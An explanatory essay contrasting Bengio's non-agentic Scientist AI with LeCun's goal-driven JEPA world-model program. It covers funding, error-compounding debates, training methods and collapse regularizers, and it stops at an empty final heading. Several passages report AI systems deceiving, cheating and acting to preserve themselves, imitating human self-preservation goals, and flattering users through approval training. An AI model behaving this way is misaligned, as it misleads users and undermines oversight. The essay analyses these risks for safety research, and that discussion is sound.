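# Why Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun draw opposite conclusions about AI agency

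## The two programs and the terms of the dispute

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI systems. Both now argue that training a model to predict the next piece of a text, the usual way of building those systems, is a poor foundation for more advanced ones. Both want to build instead on a world model, a learned model that predicts how the world is or will be, including the results of actions. They disagree about whether such a system should have goals. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, which estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. LeCun proposes objective-driven AI, which is built around goals and chooses its actions by working out which would serve them best.

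A blog essay, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), quotes LeCun as calling his recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's." He recommends that AI systems have goals and that designers build them so that they can only fulfill the goals people give them, within safety guardrails.

Bengio and LeCun share much of their scientific history. In a published dialogue, Manyika and LeCun (2026) recall the time, fifteen years earlier, when LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were trying to revive interest in neural networks. Their views have since diverged. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three not deeply concerned about the technology's risks.

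### LawZero and AMI Labs

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he said he was responding to evidence that the most advanced models were beginning to deceive, cheat, hack and act to preserve themselves. The organization began with US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. In August 2025 it received a Gates Foundation grant, which LawZero (2025) said would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

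Government money came later and in much larger amounts. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The two governments announced the funding on September 16. News reports gave the sum as CAD 300 million, or about US$216 million in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), but LawZero (2026) wrote "up to" that amount. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership on computing capacity in Canada, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

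LeCun chose to pursue his program commercially. In November 2025, after twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Within a month he was raising money for a startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that it would be based in Paris, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive. In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office (Bloomberg, 2026, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*).

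AMI's first funding round is nearly five times the most that LawZero can receive from the two governments. In early June 2026, however, AMI had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LawZero's researchers also describe Scientist AI as unfinished, so the dispute is largely about designs rather than finished systems.

### Training, prediction and world models

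A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At first the weights are random and the outputs are useless. To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the output on an example is bad and low when it is good. A program then computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. The choice of loss matters a good deal for this dispute because training pushes a network toward whatever lowers the loss, including behavior the designers did not intend.

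In next-token prediction, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network reads the beginning of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for that step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The network therefore minimizes its average loss by matching how often each continuation occurs.

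Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, use the term self-supervised learning for any training in which a system predicts hidden parts of its data from visible parts. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden parts are the answers. Supervised learning relies on labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward that depends on how well they turn out. Dawid and LeCun estimate that one self-supervised example supplies millions of bits of information, a labeled example between 10 and 10,000, and a reinforcement-learning trial only a few.

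Both programs limit their use of reinforcement learning, but for different reasons. LeCun objects mainly that trial and error is slow and dangerous in the real world. A program can play a game over and over, but a car that learns this way needs time for every trial and may kill somebody. Bengio's colleagues worry that if the reward depends on an output's effects on the world, training favors outputs that influence the world, and the system can develop a goal that no one specified. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview of its design, therefore rules out standard reinforcement learning for the part of the system that estimates probabilities.

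Inference is running a trained network on new inputs. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, but goals can still enter. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. But they say the code and instructions around it can easily make it behave as if it were, because the text it imitates comes from people who had goals. LeCun's architecture is designed to search for a good plan during inference by trying out possible actions inside its world model.

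In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that a world model predicts where a sequence of actions will lead, which makes reasoning and planning possible. In his position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the world model also fills in what the senses miss. He gives the example of a driver approaching a bend. A self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement-learning trials to learn that taking the bend too fast ends badly, whereas a person who knows some everyday physics can foresee the skid and slow down. LeCun wants machines to acquire such knowledge largely by observation, using the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable detail.

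Bengio's group has a broader aim. Fornasiere and colleagues want a model of the causes behind everything we observe, "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". A user consults it by asking how probable a statement is. Much of the model remains implicit in the network's weights, but a separate component, the generator, proposes hypotheses that make parts of it explicit.

The two kinds of world model would have to answer some of the same questions. For example, the LawZero overview suggests asking Scientist AI whether steering left will keep a vehicle from hitting a child who is crossing the road, and LeCun's planner would need to know this too. LeCun's design then uses the prediction directly to choose an action, while the core component of Bengio's only outputs the probability.

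### What counts as agency

Fornasiere and colleagues define agency as the degree to which something exerts rational control over the world. This is more exact than the everyday sense, in which an agent is roughly anything that acts. They break agency down into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, since it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, lacks it if trained with the plain −log *p* loss, which rewards only fidelity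 to the data. But a small change to the loss, such as counting one category double, is enough to give the classifier a preference. A hospital might well want a program that chooses between "tumor" and "no tumor" to lean toward "tumor", and that lean would still count as a preference in this sense.

The argument for Scientist AI starts from the premise that removing any one of these components greatly reduces the danger. Fornasiere and colleagues present this as an assumption rather than a result. A highly intelligent system cannot affect the world without some means of acting, and without goals it has no reason to use those means in any particular direction. LawZero therefore aims for high intelligence while restricting affordances and, above all, goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that only answers questions has some affordances, because a forecast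 can change the world if people act on it.

LeCun's architecture is fully an agent by the same standard, as he intends. In his 2022 paper he sets out to construct "autonomous intelligent agents", and the AMI Labs website describes agentic systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan how to complete a task, subject to safety guardrails. LeCun and Bengio could agree on every definition above and still disagree about whether designers can specify goals well enough to trust a machine that pursues them.

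### The two designs side by side

In the table, "energy" is LeCun's name for a number that is low when a state is desirable and high when it is not. The "Predictor", called the "estimator" in the LawZero overview, is the component of Scientist AI that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

| | LeCun: objective-driven AI | Bengio: Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is predicted | Future states of the world, given possible actions | Whether a statement about the world is true |
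| Form of the output | A sequence of actions with low predicted energy | A probability, or no answer |
| Where goals sit | In a cost module inside the system | Outside the Predictor, in the code and people that use it |
| Who or what acts | The system's own actor module | A person, surrounding code or another AI agent |
| Main safety claim | The system can only pursue the goals it has, within guardrails | Training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor |

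Scientist AI could be used in an agent, and Bengio does not oppose AI agents altogether. The description "non-agentic" applies to the Predictor. The technical paper on the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), places any agency that the whole system needs in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the Predictor, connects it to tools and controls what is released. The paper states that its guarantees leave room for the Predictor to form part of an agentic system. The simplest such use is as a guardrail. Another AI proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio wrote in his launch statement that he also hoped to explore how to design safe agents on this foundation.

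This narrows the safety claim. Bengio and colleagues argue, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to yield a Predictor whose own hidden aims lead to harm. Their claim doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse by people. Somebody could therefore build a harmful agent around a perfectly honest Predictor without contradicting the paper.

LeCun would hard-wire a machine's basic drives and prohibitions but let its goals change with the task, rather than give it one fixed goal for life. The drives and prohibitions sit in the intrinsic cost, the part of the cost module that training cannot alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) mentions damage to the agent, wasted energy and violations of hard-coded constraints as things the intrinsic cost might register. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the rest of the system, including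 the cost, for each task. A household robot built this way might set the table in the morning and fold laundry in the afternoon, with the same built-in penalty for bumping into people throughout.

LeCun calls the hard-wired intrinsic cost immutable, but he also allows the configurator to modulate it to drive different behavior at different times. He seems to mean that learning cannot rewrite the basic costs, which leaves open how strongly they affect any given task. Much of that depends on the configurator, and in 2022 Meta AI listed how to construct and train it among the parts of the architecture that researchers had yet to define.

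## Two objections to next-token prediction

LeCun objects to next-token prediction mainly because he thinks it cannot produce real intelligence, while Bengio objects mainly because he thinks it produces intelligence with goals that nobody chose. New evidence about what language models can do therefore affects the two objections differently.

### Compounding errors

A language model writes one token at a time. It picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and reads the longer text to pick the next one. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. LeCun pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, in which the correct answers occupy one small part. At each token there is some probability *e* that the model steps out of that part, and in his picture it never gets back. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides of a talk at New York University, gives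 the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.01, the chance is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concludes that nobody can fix this "without a major redesign".

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) grants in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. He identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. LeCun's 2025 slide includes the independence assumption in parentheses, but the same slide in his *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) did not.

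Dropping the assumption of independence does not settle the matter, because dependence between errors can raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors in long repetitive tasks accumulate faster than the simple formula predicts, as if one error made others more likely. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in ordinary text accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts, because most tokens are easy once the context is clear and the risk is concentrated in a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They cite a measurement that puts these at about 9% of natural text. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carried a 1% risk of error and the others carried none, the chance of a correct answer would be 40%, compared with 0.004%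 if every token carried that risk.

That is a large improvement, but it only postpones the decline. With the same 9% share, the chance at 10,000 tokens is about 0.01%. The chance avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

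LeCun's formula does not require errors to be fully independent. It requires only that the chance of a first mistake stays at *e* after any stretch of correct text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested both whether that chance stays constant and what happens after a mistake. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Even so, the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, got almost every first step right but had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

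The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record was fully correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in the record, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. This is worse than LeCun's formula allows for, because the formula doesn't account for earlier errors making later ones more likely.

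The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. At turn 100, these models were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. A related test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, which by LeCun's formula requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

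The formula also explains why small gains in accuracy matter so much. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.7/*e* steps, so an error rate of 1% allows about 70 steps and a rate of 0.1% allows about 700. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress that looks slow on short tasks can be very fast on long ones.

The assumption that a model can't repair its errors is the weakest of the three. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, considers the success of such inner monologue a complete refutation of LeCun. Other programs can also check a model's work. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a proof checker that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof, so that the model can try another when a step is rejected.

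The clearest demonstration comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate should fail after about 100. The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a language model and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with this probability:

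*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle is roughly 99%. Their system did finish without an error, using relatively small models with no special training in reasoning.

This worked partly because someone had already divided the puzzle into tiny steps. Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on whole answers, instead of on each step, helped only slightly. Researchers still worry about long, unchecked outputs. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls the inability to undo an early error the main structural weakness of autoregressive models. So LeCun's argument holds for a model that writes at length without checking its work, but it doesn't establish a limit for systems that can check and retry.

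### Computation, planning and data

LeCun also objects that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, because the text passes through a fixed number of layers whether the next word is obvious or depends on a difficult calculation. But a model can do more computation before it answers by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token brings another pass through the network. Sinha and colleagues found that even very large models could not chain more than about six additions when they had to answer at once, while some managed hundreds or thousands with written reasoning.

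He also holds that these models do not plan. In his 2024 slides, he said they were at best comparable to the brain's language areas and asked what would serve as the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning. He uses "planning" to mean searching through possible actions, so producing a sequence of plausible tokens does not count, even when the tokens describe a plan.

Failures on long tasks are poor evidence for this objection. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the full plan, and the models still made mistakes carrying it out. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute errors on arithmetic and similar tasks to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that weighs earlier tokens. These inaccuracies add up until the model produces a wrong token. A formula based on this idea, with two adjustable numbers, closely matched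 the accuracy of three models on a variety of tasks. Raju and Netrapalli offer this explanation as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses when tasks get long.

LeCun's remaining objection is that text carries too little information about the physical world. He supports it by comparing a language model with a four-year-old child. In 2024 he calculated that the child had taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a model had from text. By September 2025 his figures were almost equal, at 1.1 × 10^14 bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10^14 for the model. The training sets had grown, but he had also cut his estimate of the data rate of each optic nerve fiber from ten bytes a second to one.

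A ratio that falls this far in eighteen months is weak evidence, and raw bytes are a crude measure of knowledge because one moment of vision looks much like the next. LeCun's better point is that most human and animal knowledge is not verbal. A model could read a great deal about dishwashers without learning how a wet plate behaves in the hand. Developers have partly responded to this. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 blog post, that training now includes images and videos related to the text.

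### The results of 2026

LeCun's 2024 list of things that language models were not good for is out of date. It included reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean. A long proof is a severe test of the compounding argument because a single bad step can ruin the proof.

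ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what LeCun means by planning. Players must work out the rules and the goal of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference suggests that the software around a model matters a lot, which fits the evidence on error correction.

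LeCun had already allowed for such successes. According to Dina, he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. Proofs and programs are such sequences, but sensory data are continuous and only partly predictable. In his slides, he maintains that predicting sensory data in full detail does not work. He asks why systems that can prove theorems have not led to a domestic robot, when any ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without practice.

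Researchers have now tried something close to his example. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practiced five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

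LeCun could fairly cite the dishwasher as support for his view. The tasks that went best had short, exact solutions, and the models worked by writing and running code, so skill with symbols probably helped. But robots support his case less than they did a year ago, and that includes real machines. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that OpenAI's success rate on 16 tasks with two-armed robots rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model in the test had done.

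Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems for controlling robots, and two general language models now rank above the systems designed for the purpose. But most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes the first GPT-6 Astra pausing for seconds before its next movement. Some of the specialized systems it beat are also language models, with further training on robot demonstrations, so the ranking is little evidence of how a planner of LeCun's kind would do.

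It is debatable whether these systems still count as next-token predictors. Bengio describes three kinds of reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on human text. One teaches the model to reason before it answers, another to act through tools, and a third to behave in ways that human raters approve of. The model still outputs one token at a time, each with a probability, but the probabilities are no longer forecasts of what a person would write next, because training has shifted them toward whatever earned a reward. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is one reason reasoning models stopped repeating their own mistakes.

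As a training method, next-token prediction is only the first stage in building today's models. LeCun can reasonably say that imitating text was not enough, but he can't take credit for the remedy. In 2024 he recommended abandoning reinforcement learning in favor of planning, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan turns out badly. He also argued against the autoregressive form itself, which developers have kept. By changing the training and adding checks, they got much further than "doomed" would suggest.

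### Imitation and approval

Bengio objects that a model successfully trained to predict human text also learns to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. To predict the next line of a blackmailer's letter, for instance, a model has to pick up on what the blackmailer wants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper in which Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, argues that a prompt evokes a particular kind of writer and that the model continues the text as that writer would, pursuing goals the user may never have mentioned. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so Bengio expects models to pick them up too.

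Human writing is also full of kindness and good sense, and developers try to evoke a helpful character instead of a dangerous one. The 2025 paper accepts that much safety work does this, but objects that no developer can anticipate every context and that users have repeatedly found prompts that undo the training. Imitating people also doesn't limit a model to human ability. The model learns from the writing of a huge number of people, and it can work faster than a person, use tools and run as many copies at once.

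Approval training adds a different goal. Developers show human raters several answers, or use another AI system to predict what the raters would say, and adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Suppose a user is sure that an antibiotic will cure a cold. The model could warmly agree, or it could explain that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. If raters prefer agreement even slightly more often, training pushes the model toward it. The result is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Bengio regards sycophancy as the example of misaligned behavior that most people have experienced, and notes that it can have tragic results when a model confirms a false belief.

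The developers wanted true and useful answers, but they got a model that flatters because approval was the nearest thing they could measure. LawZero argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please also trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence what it produces. By LawZero's definition of goal-directedness, this gives the model a preference about the world, namely that the user should be pleased.

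Sycophancy alone does not prove that much. A model could agree with people out of something like habit, without predicting the effect of its words. Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses and describes words like "seek" as shorthand for how a trained system behaves. The example does show that rewarding approval can teach a model something other than honesty, including in products that millions of people use. It is harder to determine whether the same pressures also explain the more serious misbehavior of AI agents in 2026.

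A model's ability matters to the argument because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The 2025 paper illustrates the law with an apocryphal nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and a few enormous, equally useless ones when it was set by weight. A less capable optimizer might have met the quota by making ordinary nails. Similarly, a weak model may earn approval mostly by being helpful, while a stronger one is better at finding whatever else raters reward, including flattery they do not notice. Better raters could offset some of this, but they would have to improve along with the models.

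### Where the two critiques cross

LeCun objects to language models on safety grounds as well as capability grounds. He says that they "are not controllable" and that nobody can make them factual or non-toxic. He wants systems that are safe by design instead of by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model to correct its behavior). In 2024 he said that language models behave badly partly because they mimic what is in the training set, which is very close to Bengio's point about imitation.

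Bengio objects to how language models reason and how confident they are. They assign probabilities to wording, so a model may give a high probability to the words "AI will never surpass humans" because many people have written them. That probability is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Telling the model to make only true statements does not solve the problem, because the training text includes people who promise to tell the truth and then lie or get things wrong. The 2025 paper also warns that models trained to imitate people copy their levels of confidence, including the hedging of pundits protecting their reputations and the certainty of novices. Bengio proposes contextualization, which records who made a claim separately from whether it is true.

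Both men doubt that fine-tuning can make a language model trustworthy, but they fear different failures. LeCun mostly expects a system to make mistakes because it does not understand the world, while Bengio is more afraid that it will understand the world well and use that understanding to pursue the wrong goal. If the models had stopped improving, LeCun would look right and Bengio's worry would be less pressing, because a system that loses track of what it is doing after a few hundred tokens cannot carry out much of a plan.

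The models have not stalled, and the proofs, the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the robot tests all weaken LeCun's objection, which now rests largely on the physical world and on speed and reliability within it. The same results strengthen Bengio's objection only in part, because none of them measures how often a model acquires a goal that its developers did not intend. But his argument also needs systems that can search well for ways to reach a goal, whatever it is, and that part became much easier to believe in 2026.

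## How LeCun's world model learns to predict

LeCun's program depends on learning about the physical world from video and other sensory data. His method for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In 2022 he wrote that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. Researchers have since built and tested the basic version of JEPA, but some of the parts he considered most important exist only in early form.

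### One training step

A JEPA consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an input, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called its representation. The predictor takes the representation of one input and estimates the representation of another.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe a small JEPA called LeWM. It learns from recordings of simulated agents, which contain video frames and the agents' actions between them. One training step goes as follows:

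1. The encoder turns the current frame, *x*, into a representation *s_x* of 192 numbers.
2. The encoder turns the next frame, *y*, into a representation *s_y*.
3. The predictor receives *s_x* and the action, and outputs an estimate of *s_y*.
4. The training program computes the squared distance between the estimate and the actual *s_y*, and adjusts the weights of both networks to make it smaller.

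Nobody labels the frames, and no reward enters the training. LeCun's general version also gives the predictor a latent variable, *z*, which stands for whatever about *y* nobody could work out from *x*. The energy is the prediction error:

*E*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *D*(*s_y*, Pred(*s_x*, *z*))

Here *D* is a distance. The energy is low when *y* is a plausible continuation of *x* and high when it is not. If *z* is unknown, the system tries different values and keeps the one that gives the lowest energy.

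### Why it predicts representations

No model can predict every pixel of a video. LeCun gives the examples of carpet texture, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond, which are unpredictable over any long period and matter little to most tasks. A model that outputs pixels must still account for these details, but a JEPA's encoder can leave them out of *s_y* so that the predictor doesn't have to guess them.

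He illustrates the advantage with the example of a driver. A driver can predict quite accurately where the car will go over the next few seconds for given movements of the wheel and pedals. Nobody can do this for a whole journey, because the exact path depends on other cars, traffic lights and pedestrians. But the driver can predict roughly when the car will arrive, because that forecast leaves out the other cars and keeps only the approximate route.

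Some evidence supports this choice. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a comparison in which training on prediction, rather than on reconstructing the input, made video models' representations informative about actions. The drawback is that people can't easily see what a JEPA predicts, since its output is a list of numbers rather than a picture.

A detail that is hard to predict may still be important, however. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWM's predictions for a robot arm back into images. The images kept the overall scene but lost some finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, which a robot needs to pick things up. LeCun anticipated the problem in 2022 and suggested also training the system to predict quantities relevant to the task. That would help, but designers would have to know in advance which ones matter.

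### Collapse and the early remedies

A JEPA can reduce its prediction error to zero by throwing away all the information in its input, which a network that must reproduce the pixels cannot do. If the encoder gives every frame the same representation, say 192 zeros, the predictor only has to output 192 zeros to be right every time. The energy is then zero for any pair of frames, even if they come from unrelated videos. Researchers call this collapse. It can also be partial, when the representations vary along only a few of the available dimensions.

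Contrastive training uses mismatched examples to prevent collapse. The program pairs a frame with a continuation from another video and trains the network to give that pair a high energy. LeCun distrusts this method because somebody has to find suitable mismatches, and because training raises the energy only where mismatches are supplied. In the worst case, the number of mismatches needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension doubled that number, 20 dimensions would require about a million examples.

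He prefers regularization, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes uninformative representations directly. His main example in 2022 was VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization. It penalizes any number in the representation that varies too little across a batch of inputs, which rules out the 192 zeros. It also penalizes correlations between the numbers, because otherwise the encoder could avoid the first penalty by repeating one useful number 192 times.

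Many later JEPAs, including Meta's I-JEPA for images and V-JEPA for video, instead compute *s_y* with a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first that the loss does not adjust directly. This works in practice, but researchers only partly understand why. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

### A Gaussian target

LeJEPA replaces these safeguards with one requirement, that the representations across a batch follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun reason that designers don't know what tasks people will later use the representations for. If the representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, a simple readout will do worse on at least one task. They prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes the worst-case error under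 their assumptions.

Checking the shape of a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the regularizer, SIGReg, checks it one direction at a time. It projects each representation in the batch onto random directions, producing one number per direction, and measures how far the numbers in each direction depart from a bell curve. If the projections match the bell curve in every direction, the whole distribution must match the bell curve's multidimensional equivalent. SIGReg picks new directions at every training step.

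An example in the paper shows what this adds to VICReg. Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers and, when plotted as points, the representations form an X, with half of them on each diagonal. Each number can follow a perfect bell curve, and the two can be uncorrelated, so VICReg does not penalize this arrangement. But if SIGReg projects the points onto one of the diagonals, half of them land exactly on zero, which no bell curve would produce.

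LeJEPA used SIGReg to train without a second encoder, whereas removing such parts from earlier methods reduced their accuracy to chance. A simple classifier using LeJEPA's representations reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

The guarantee against collapse is weaker in practice. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 representations that had 64 dimensions but used only 48, and adjusted them to score well on SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as Gaussian. When the representations used only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of the batches. Testing more random directions did not help. Even a true Gaussian sample spreads more in some directions than others by chance, and with 256 points this noise is nearly as large as the effect of losing a quarter of the dimensions. A batch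 of 1,024 points was large enough for the test to detect that only 48 dimensions were used.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that the target itself is too strict because it conflicts with the prediction loss. That loss is lowest when ambiguous images get shorter representations (vectors closer to zero), while an isotropic Gaussian requires length to be independent of direction. Their regularizer, PolarReg, drops this requirement. On ImageNet-1k, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. This criticism of SIGReg is serious, but it hardly applies to JEPA, because PolarReg trains the same kind of model and also needs no mismatched examples.

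A representation can avoid collapse and still mix up the information it contains, for instance by combining an object's position with its color. In late May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero gave conditions that rule this out in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* They imagine a world with a few underlying variables, such as the joint angles of a robot, and a camera that turns them into images in some complicated way. The variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each changes from one moment to the next with some added noise. If the variables are also Gaussian, the representation that minimizes LeJEPA's loss recovers them exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Within this class of worlds, this holds only for the Gaussian distribution. The team checked the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard background results.

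The proof relies on the fact that LeJEPA's loss favors representations that change little between neighboring frames. Suppose a joint angle has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next. A representation that copies the angle keeps that correlation, but one based on the square of the angle has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and one based on higher powers has an even lower correlation. Any distortion of this kind therefore raises the loss.

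Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated arm with two joints. They measured success partly by R², the share of the variation in the representation that a linear function of the joint angles explains. When they drew the angles from a Gaussian, R² reached 0.95. When they used recordings of an arm pursuing goals, it never exceeded 0.5. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, with an R² of about 0.8 for both joints in the best case, but this was still below the Gaussian result. The recordings broke several of the theory's assumptions at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. The researchers recommend collecting data by something close to random exploration. Purposeful movement covers only a narrow range of positions, so a robot that does only useful work may collect poor data for its own world model.

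Their experiments also give some support to LeCun's distrust of contrastive training. In a test with 2,048 underlying variables, a linear readout of the representation recovered the variables almost perfectly after training with SIGReg or VICReg (R² above 0.999), but reached an R² of only 0.73 after training with InfoNCE, a popular contrastive method. However, the team kept one of InfoNCE's settings fixed throughout and attributes the decline to that setting.

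### Several futures and longer time spans

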